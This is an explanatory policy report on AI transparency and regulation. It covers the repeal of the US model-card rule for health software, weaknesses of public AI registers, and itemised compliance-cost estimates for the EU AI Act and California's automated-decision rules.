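Since January 2025, a US rule has required developers of federally certified health-record software to give the organisations that use it 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, such as an alert for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that these facts, known as a model card, include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is meant for, what data it learned from and how well it performs. Developers also have to manage the tool's risks.

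ONC, the responsible federal office, has decided to withdraw these requirements. Its December 2025 proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria. The final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes only 14 but still ends the model-card requirement. It takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so as of early December developers must still provide the cards.

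ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Most commenters opposed the change. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels. Other critics replied that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and check software.

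The critics have the better argument about who reads the cards. A hospital decides once whether to install a sepsis alert, before its doctors see thousands of alerts, and the people making that decision need to know whether the developer tested the tool on patients like theirs. Hospitals can't always rely on the FDA for this, because many of these tools fall outside its review of medical devices. No documented case came to light of a hospital rejecting or changing a tool because of a card, but this is only weak evidence that the cards were useless, since such decisions are rarely public and the requirement has existed for less than two years.

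From 28 December, a hospital that wants these facts will have to ask for them in its contract. A large hospital group can probably insist on getting them, but a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the seller offers.

### Why entries are missing or out of date

In most of these schemes, the agency that uses a system also decides whether to list it and how risky it is. American agencies identified 110 systems that looked high-impact and then decided they were not. Many argued that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. An official who reads a score before deciding can almost always say that she also considered something else. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Canada's directive is closer to Friedler's test, because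 it covers systems that support decisions as well as those that make them.

An agency that buys software can publish only what it knows, and the seller may refuse to reveal the training data or error rates. The hospital rule avoided this problem by placing the duty on the developer. Without such a rule, the agency has to demand the information before it signs the contract, or its entry may contain little more than the seller's marketing claims. OMB lets agencies certify on a single form that they use common commercial products, but *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires a separate entry for each high-impact use.

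Entries also become outdated because systems change between yearly reports. ICE began using a translation tool in immigration interviews in June 2025, but the public inventory did not show it as in use until July 2026. Some agencies don't keep the identification numbers that would let readers track a system from year to year.

Few people have the job of finding such mistakes. In the United States, Congress's auditor, the GAO, examined earlier inventories and told 15 agencies to correct theirs. But even an accurate list of systems does not show whether the systems work. Dutch News' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) describes faulty algorithms in the Netherlands, which has one of the larger registers.

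### Who reads the registers

Defenders of registers can answer that people who are refused a benefit were never the main readers. DSIT's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2021) lists civil society groups, journalists, academic researchers and other public bodies as its intended readers. People have used the American inventories in this way. FedScoop's reporters compared two versions of the Homeland Security list and found the late entry and the deleted safeguards, and outside specialists then publicly criticised the changes.

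Registers and impact assessments can also help the agencies themselves. In 2021 a Dutch ministry wrongly told parliament that its group fraud investigations had not used the childcare risk model. A reliable record of where the model's scores went would have helped the ministry. A department that has to complete Canada's questionnaire may also notice a problem and fix it before launch, without outsiders knowing.

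This is a good reason to keep registers, but it also raises the standard they have to meet. Journalists and auditors need old versions, stable identification numbers and searchable files. Published information can still be hard to find. Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their AI since February 2025, and ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many were hard to find or uninformative.

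There is much less evidence that a register entry itself led an agency to change or stop a system. No such case came to light for Canada, Britain, the Dutch register or New York City's list. Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check because of the city's own live trial. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*, rather than the city's yearly list, reported that the MyCity chatbot seemed unable to give accurate or consistent answers.

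A Medicare pilot shows what more useful disclosure could contain. Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, is testing AI that helps decide in advance whether to approve treatment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had to sue for the records. According to Nonalgorithmic, the government had sent compliance demands to four of the six suppliers without telling the public. In Texas the software approved 62% of requests and human review raised the figure to 84%, so reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that the software had not.

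Even if a register entry correctly lists human review of such requests, readers can't tell from that how often the software was wrong. An agency that logs the software's recommendation and the final decision could publish the reversal rate every year without revealing anything about the model.

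## Adding up the cost of compliance

The cost of a legal duty depends on what an organisation already does. An agency that logs its software's recommendations can publish how often staff reverse them at almost no expense, but an agency without logs has to build a logging system first. Most disputes about the cost of AI rules are about how much organisations already do. Nearly all the cost figures are forecasts, because the main duties in Europe, Colorado and California had not started by December 2026.

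### The parts of an estimate

Suppose the German company wants to know what the AI Act will cost it for its hiring tool. It has to add up:

- set-up, such as writing procedures and training staff, which it pays for once however many tools it sells
- documentation and testing for each tool
- the parts of this work that it must repeat every year
- outside auditors, if the law or its customers insist on them
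- delay, meaning the profit it loses while a finished tool waits for checks
- accuracy, if it has to choose a model that predicts less well.

The company then subtracts the cost of whatever it would have done anyway. It already tests whether its hiring tool ranks applicants well, because nobody would buy a tool that didn't work, so that testing is not a cost of the law. An economist can instead subtract the cost of everything that older laws already require, whether or not firms do it. The second method gives a lower figure, and a firm that has been ignoring the older laws will pay much more than that figure.

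For a firm with *n* systems over *T* years, the sum is

total = *F* + *n* × (*p* + *T* × *r*)

where *F* is the cost to the whole firm, *p* is the one-off cost of each system and *r* is its yearly cost. Each system's share of *F* is *F*/*n*. If *F* is €200,000, a firm with one system has to recover all of it from that system, and a firm with 50 needs only €4,000 from each.

### Europe's figure for one system

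Before the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it hired the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies to estimate the cost of complying. Their *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* uses the Standard Cost Model. It lists the tasks each duty would create, estimates the minutes each would take, and multiplies the time by €32 an hour, a typical wage in the information and communication sector. It then adds the cost of purchases and extra staff. Documentation, for example, takes 2,231 minutes, or about 37 hours, which comes to €1,190. It also needs 5% of a data officer's time, at €3,200 a year.

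| Duty | Tasks at €32 an hour | Extra staff, per year | Purchases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | – | – | €2,763 |
| Documentation | €1,190 | €3,200 | – | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 | – | – | €3,627 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €2,533 | €3,200 | €5,000 | €10,733 |
| Human oversight | €864 | €6,400 | €500 | €7,764 |
| All five | €10,977 | €12,800 | €5,500 | €29,277 |

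The researchers assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop, so the five duties would add about 17%.

The European Commission arrived at a much lower figure in its own impact assessment. It left out the cost of robustness and accuracy, because a firm has to make sure its product works anyway, and it assigned the cost of human oversight to the organisation using the system. That left €10,780 for the provider. The Commission then took off about a third for work that firms would do without the law, which brought the cost to €6,000 to €7,000 per system, or about 4% of the development cost.

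This is probably too low for a firm that starts with little in place. The documentation figure includes €3,200 of yearly pay, yet the summary table in the European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* lists the whole €6,000 to €7,000 as a one-off cost. The study also allows 1,800 minutes for answering queries about the system, in a column labelled "per month", but the total counts that time only once. If the label is right, a year of queries would cost €11,520 instead of €960.

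The hourly rate matters even more. The tasks in the table add up to 343 hours. BSI (2025), a company that assesses products against the AI Act, charges €9,630 for 20 hours of support, which is nearly as much as the study's estimate for all 343 hours. A large company's staff can do most of this work for about €32 an hour, but a small company may have to buy some of it at BSI's prices.

The Commission itself cites a survey in which 40% of small and medium-sized firms had spent more than €10,000 on complying with the GDPR in its first year, and 16% had spent more than €50,000. In another report it cites, the privacy software company DataGrail says an average organisation spent 2,000 to 4,000 hours in meetings alone. DataGrail benefits if compliance looks laborious, and the GDPR covers a whole firm rather than one system. Even so, both sources report what firms had spent, and they suggest that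 343 hours is too low.

The allowance for human oversight is also small and pays for about 200 hours a year. The retail chain's recruiter would need 158 hours, most of a year's budget, to read the unopened applications from a single round of hiring.

The Commission argues that the true figure may be lower still, because firms in sensitive fields face a suspicious public and have to take more care than the average firm. This is plausible for banks, whose examiners have asked about their models for years, but less so for New York's employers, few of whom posted an audit.

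### Whether a quality management system is new

The best-known competing estimate is about 60 times higher. Benjamin Mueller, in a report for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated that a small or medium-sized firm could pay up to €400,000. Most of the difference comes from the quality management system that the AI Act requires of every provider of a high-risk system. This is a set of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting products, with named people responsible for each.

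CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), a reply to Mueller by the think tank that had led the Commission's study, puts the cost of a completely new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for upkeep. CEPS suspects that Mueller simply added €330,000 and €71,400. Here is how the bill for a firm with one system grows as more items count as new:

| What counts as a new cost | Running total |
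|---|---|
| The provider's three duties, less what it does already | €6,000–7,000 |
| The same duties with nothing subtracted | €10,780 |
| Robustness and accuracy as well | €21,513 |
| Human oversight as well | €29,277 |
| A new quality management system as well | €222,277–359,277 |
| Its first year of upkeep as well | €293,677–430,677 |

The quality management system accounts for about 95% of the difference between the figure at the top of the table and the highest figure at the bottom. Commission staff told WIRED that including its cost would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already have one (Khari Johnson, *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’*, 2021).

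The impact assessment supports this claim for only some companies. It notes that existing law requires makers of products such as medical devices to have a quality management system. It also presumes that sellers of remote biometric identification have one, because no customer would risk its reputation on a system without quality control. Neither argument covers a start-up that sells hiring software. Such a company assesses its own product, so no outside body has asked to see its procedures, but the Act still requires it to have them.

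Even a firm with a certified quality management system may have to change it. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes an October 2025 draft European standard for quality management systems under the AI Act, which has its own requirements for documents and evidence. But the final Act lets providers scale the system to the size of their organisation, so a company of ten people should not need one that costs €330,000.

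The Commission's figure is therefore reasonable for an established device maker, and €200,000 or more is possible for a young software company with no written procedures. Mueller wrongly presented the extreme case as typical. In his press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, he also applies the €400,000 to a firm that "deploys" a high-risk system. The retail chain deploys such a system but needs no quality management system, because that duty falls on the provider.

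According to Portfolio Adviser, Mueller also warned that a business with a turnover of €10 million would lose 40% of its profit. That follows if the firm normally earns €1 million and pays the full €400,000. But most of the €400,000 is for set-up, so the loss would fall to about 7% of profit in the second year, when the firm would pay only for upkeep.

Tech Monitor records an exchange about leaving what firms already do out of cost estimates. Mueller asked why the law is needed if companies already make their systems robust and accurate. The Commission replied that people's rights and safety cannot depend on companies' good will. Both have a point. A duty that every firm already meets adds no costs or benefits, so an official who assumes widespread good practice when counting costs has to assume it when counting benefits too.

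### From one system to the whole economy

Mueller's other headline figure, €31 billion over five years, seems to have been calculated differently, as 17% of forecast European spending on AI. The market forecast in the Commission's impact assessment adds up to €182 billion from 2021 to 2025, and 17% of that is €30.9 billion. CEPS guessed that Mueller had done something like this, and the close match suggests it was right. The 17% covers only the five duties, so this figure, unlike the €400,000, seems to exclude the cost of a quality management system.

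It overstates the cost mainly because it applies the high-risk duties to all AI, including translation software and video games. For 2025 the steps are:

1. Spending of €66 billion multiplied by 17% gives €11.3 billion.
2. If only 10% of the spending is on high-risk systems, the cost falls to €1.1 billion.
3. If the duties add 4% instead of 17%, as the Commission assumed, it falls to about €265 million.

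The Commission's own range was €100 million to €500 million a year, based on a high-risk share of 5% to 15%. Mueller agreed that the debate depended on this share. His report classed 35% of the economy as high-risk by counting whole sectors, such as education and health. CEPS objected that the Act covers only particular uses within those sectors. In education, for instance, the proposal covered software that assesses students or decides who is admitted, but not timetabling software.

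Haataja and Bryson (2021) add in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?* that the Commission left some of the study's cost categories out of its impact assessment, and that Mueller's report seems to have missed this. It is therefore worth checking which of the two documents a quoted "Commission's estimate" comes from. A figure of €31 billion was still in use in March 2026, when Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), writing for the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, argued in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* that lawmakers should loosen the Act.

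### California's automated-decision rules

California had to publish a cost estimate before adopting its rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT). The total is easy to misread because the same package of rules also covers yearly cybersecurity audits, privacy risk assessments and changes to older privacy rules.

Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, made the first estimate for the state's privacy agency. For the ADMT rules, they assumed that a software developer would spend four to six hours a day on compliance for 60 working days. At $91.14 an hour, this costs a firm between $21,874 and $32,810 in the first year. They assumed that each later year would cost 15% to 30% as much. They used their own judgement to estimate the hours, informed by what industry experts had told them about the other rules.

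They had no data on how many of the 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy act used ADMT in ways the draft covered. They therefore tried three shares and took the average:

| Share of firms covered | Number of firms | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13,082 | $358 million |
| 50% | 26,163 | $715 million |
| 100% | 52,326 | $1,431 million |
| Average of the three | 30,524 | $835 million |

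The average is equivalent to assuming that 58% of firms are covered. More than half of it comes from the scenario in which every firm is covered, which was unlikely even though the draft also applied to some profiling and to the training of ADMT. For a reader who thought 25% was the best guess, the right figure was $358 million.

In 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed the rules to tools that replace or substantially replace human decisions. Its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) assumes that the rules cover 10% of firms, or 5,233, and lowers the ten-year total for the package from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. The first-year figures below come from the agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary*. The middle column is a rough reconstruction that divides the original ten-year total among the four parts by assuming that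 the three recurring costs decline at the same rate.

| Part of the package | Original, first year | Original, ten years (approximate) | Revised, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.0 billion | $6.2 billion | $3.44 billion |
| ADMT | $835 million | $2.5 billion | $448 million |
| Changes to older rules | $369 million | $0.4 billion | $328 million |
| Risk assessments | $207 million | $0.6 billion | $621 million |
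| Total | $3.5 billion | $9.7 billion | $4.83 billion |

The ADMT rules account for 9% of the revised $4.8 billion total, or about $85,600 per covered firm over ten years. Using the full total as the cost of regulating automated decisions overstates that cost more than tenfold.

Narrower rules explain only part of the fall in costs, although DWT's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) repeats the agency's explanation that they caused it. By the reconstruction above, the ADMT rules account for a little over two-fifths of the fall and cybersecurity audits for most of the rest. The agency simplified the audits and cut the hours it expected them to take by 25%. It also lowered its estimate in a way that saved businesses no money, by taking 30% off the hours for every firm instead of only those known to use a recognised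 security framework. It had decided that all firms should already be following one under existing law.

The 10% is also uncertain, since the agency bases it only on its own "knowledge and expertise". If the true share is 20%, the ADMT cost doubles to about $900 million. Firms decide for themselves whether a person is sufficiently involved in their decisions, so the number that spend anything could also be well below 5,233. Behnke and colleagues expected some firms to save money because Colorado's 2024 Act, since repealed, would already have required them to do similar work.

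### Benefits that belong to other rules

The agency expects the package to bring benefits of $282 billion over ten years, against a cost of $4.8 billion. The only benefits it counted are cybercrime losses that businesses would avoid, which it credits to the cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. It put no value on the benefits of the ADMT rules, such as less discrimination and a better chance of correcting a wrong refusal. The comparison is therefore no evidence either way on whether the ADMT rules are worth their $448 million cost.

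The cybercrime figure is hard to believe. The agency expects a benefit of $111 billion in the tenth year alone. Behnke and colleagues report that, according to complaints to the FBI, internet crime cost victims in California nearly $2.2 billion in 2023 and victims nationwide $37.4 billion over five years. Many victims never complain, and cybercrime is growing, but to deliver that benefit the rules would have to prevent about 50 times the losses that Californians reported in 2023.

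Costs are easier to count than benefits because firms record what they spend on wages and invoices, while the loss from a missed loan or job interview appears in nobody's accounts. A fairer test of the ADMT rules would be how much harm they need to prevent to cover their costs. If each covered firm spends about $8,560 a year and a wrongful rejection costs an applicant $5,000 on average, the rules would break even by preventing about two such rejections per firm each year. The $5,000 is an invented figure that readers can replace with their own.

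### A small vendor and a large bank

Intellera (2022), a consultancy, criticised the European study for calculating compliance costs as a fixed proportion of the AI market, without distinguishing providers from users. A single percentage hides how unevenly the costs fall. The budget below compares a vendor that has one hiring tool and €2 million in yearly revenue with a bank that has 60 credit models and €2 billion. Both build their own systems in the EU, and at first neither has any suitable procedures. The other assumptions are:

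- The quality management system costs the vendor €193,000 and the bank €330,000. From the second year, upkeep costs the vendor €71,400 and the bank three times as much.
- Each system needs €15,100 of one-off work and €6,400 of yearly staff time, as in the study's figures for providers. A third of the one-off work recurs every year, at about €5,000.
- The Act doesn't require an outside audit for these systems, but the vendor's customers and the bank's board want one. It takes 20 hours per system each year at €545 an hour, the rate BSI charges for extra hours.
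- The vendor launches its only product two months late and loses €40,000. The bank can use an old model while it waits for a new one, so it loses only €10,000 on each of the ten models it replaces every year.
- Neither gives up any accuracy.

| | Vendor | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | €193,000 | €330,000 |
| Documentation and testing | €15,100 | €906,000 |
| Staff time | €6,400 | €384,000 |
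| Outside audit | €10,900 | €654,000 |
| Delay | €40,000 | €100,000 |
| First-year total | €265,400 | €2,374,000 |
| First-year cost per system | €265,400 | €39,600 |
| First-year share of revenue | 13.3% | 0.12% |
| Total in each later year | €93,700 | €1,652,200 |
| Later share of revenue | 4.7% | 0.08% |

Although the bank pays nine times as much in total, the vendor pays nearly seven times as much per system. Subtracting the cost of work each firm already does widens the per-system gap. If both already do half of the documentation, testing and staff work, and the bank's existing procedures for managing its models cover three-quarters of the quality management system, the vendor's first-year bill falls only slightly, to €254,650. The bank's falls to about €24,700 per system, a tenth of the vendor's. If the vendor also had three-quarters of the procedures in place, its bill would fall to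 €109,900.

The number of customers sharing the cost matters as well as the vendor's revenue. A vendor that sells the same tool to 100 employers can recover €254,650 by charging each of them about €2,550. One that builds a separate tool for each of five customers has to charge each of them more than €50,000, and may also need new training data and tests for every version. The Commission's impact assessment makes the same point about bespoke systems.

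For the bank, lost accuracy could easily cost more than paperwork. In the earlier example of a lender with 20,000 applications a year, losing one percentage point of accuracy cost €590,000 if the mistakes were evenly split. Losing a tenth of a point would cost €59,000 a year, more than twice the bank's paperwork cost of €24,700 per system. The loss may well be zero, but a bank that budgets only for staff and auditors could be leaving out its largest cost.

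I have no published price for a New York hiring audit to put beside these figures.

The Commission expected an outside body to charge €1,000 to €2,000 a day for auditing a quality management system, but BSI charges €545 an hour, or €4,360 for an eight-hour day. The higher price affects firms whose systems need an outside assessment, such as some sellers of biometric identification, more than firms that sell hiring tools.

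### Adoption, competition and savings

Compliance will probably cost small firms more relative to their revenue in California too. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* estimates that, after the first year, the whole package will cost a small business $16,377 a year and a typical business $20,431. The small business pays about 80% as much, although its revenue may be a tiny fraction of the typical business's.

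The European Commission accepts that small providers have fewer products and customers to spread their costs over. It puts the average value added of a small or medium-sized firm, roughly its sales minus what it buys from others, at €174,000 a year. A bill of €7,000 is 4% of that, but a new quality management system at €193,000 would exceed it. The Commission concludes that the rules would not be a barrier to entry for small firms, but a page later it concedes that they might discourage some from entering certain markets, which fits its figures better.

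Until the AI Act's high-risk duties start, nobody can observe whether they reduce the use of AI, and forecasts conflict. Mueller predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%, and ITIF (2021) adds that his figures leave out further harm, such as founders moving abroad. The Commission expects clear rules to make customers trust AI more and buy more of it. It cites a European Parliament analysis in which a common EU framework for AI ethics would add €294.9 billion to the economy and 4.6 million jobs by 2030. None of these forecasts is based on a comparison of firms with and without such duties.

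Some lost sales would be intended. The Commission gives the example of recruitment software that is profitable only if its provider doesn't have to stop it from discriminating against women. Legislators would want the law to drive that product off the market, even though an economist counting sales would record a loss.

The few observations come from related fields. One of the employers that answered the researchers' emails about New York's hiring law had stopped using automated tools for jobs in the city but still used them elsewhere. This shows that a duty can reduce use, but one case is too few to estimate how often. The Commission also cites research on a financial "sandbox", a scheme in which firms try out products under a regulator's supervision, similar to those the AI Act provides for. Firms that entered it raised 15% more capital on average over the next two years, but regulators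 may have admitted firms that investors already liked.

Governments also claim savings from loosening the rules. A user on Futurium, a European Commission discussion site, wrote that the EU's whole digital simplification package, which covers data protection as well as AI, is expected to save up to €5 billion by 2029. The Commission estimated in 2021 that the high-risk duties would cost all providers together €100 million to €500 million a year. On that estimate, postponing them for 16 months would save roughly €130 million to €670 million. Most of the €5 billion must come from other changes, unless the Commission now thinks the AI Act costs far more than it said in 2021. The delay also only postpones much of the spending, since a vendor that needs a quality management system in December 2027 still has to build one.
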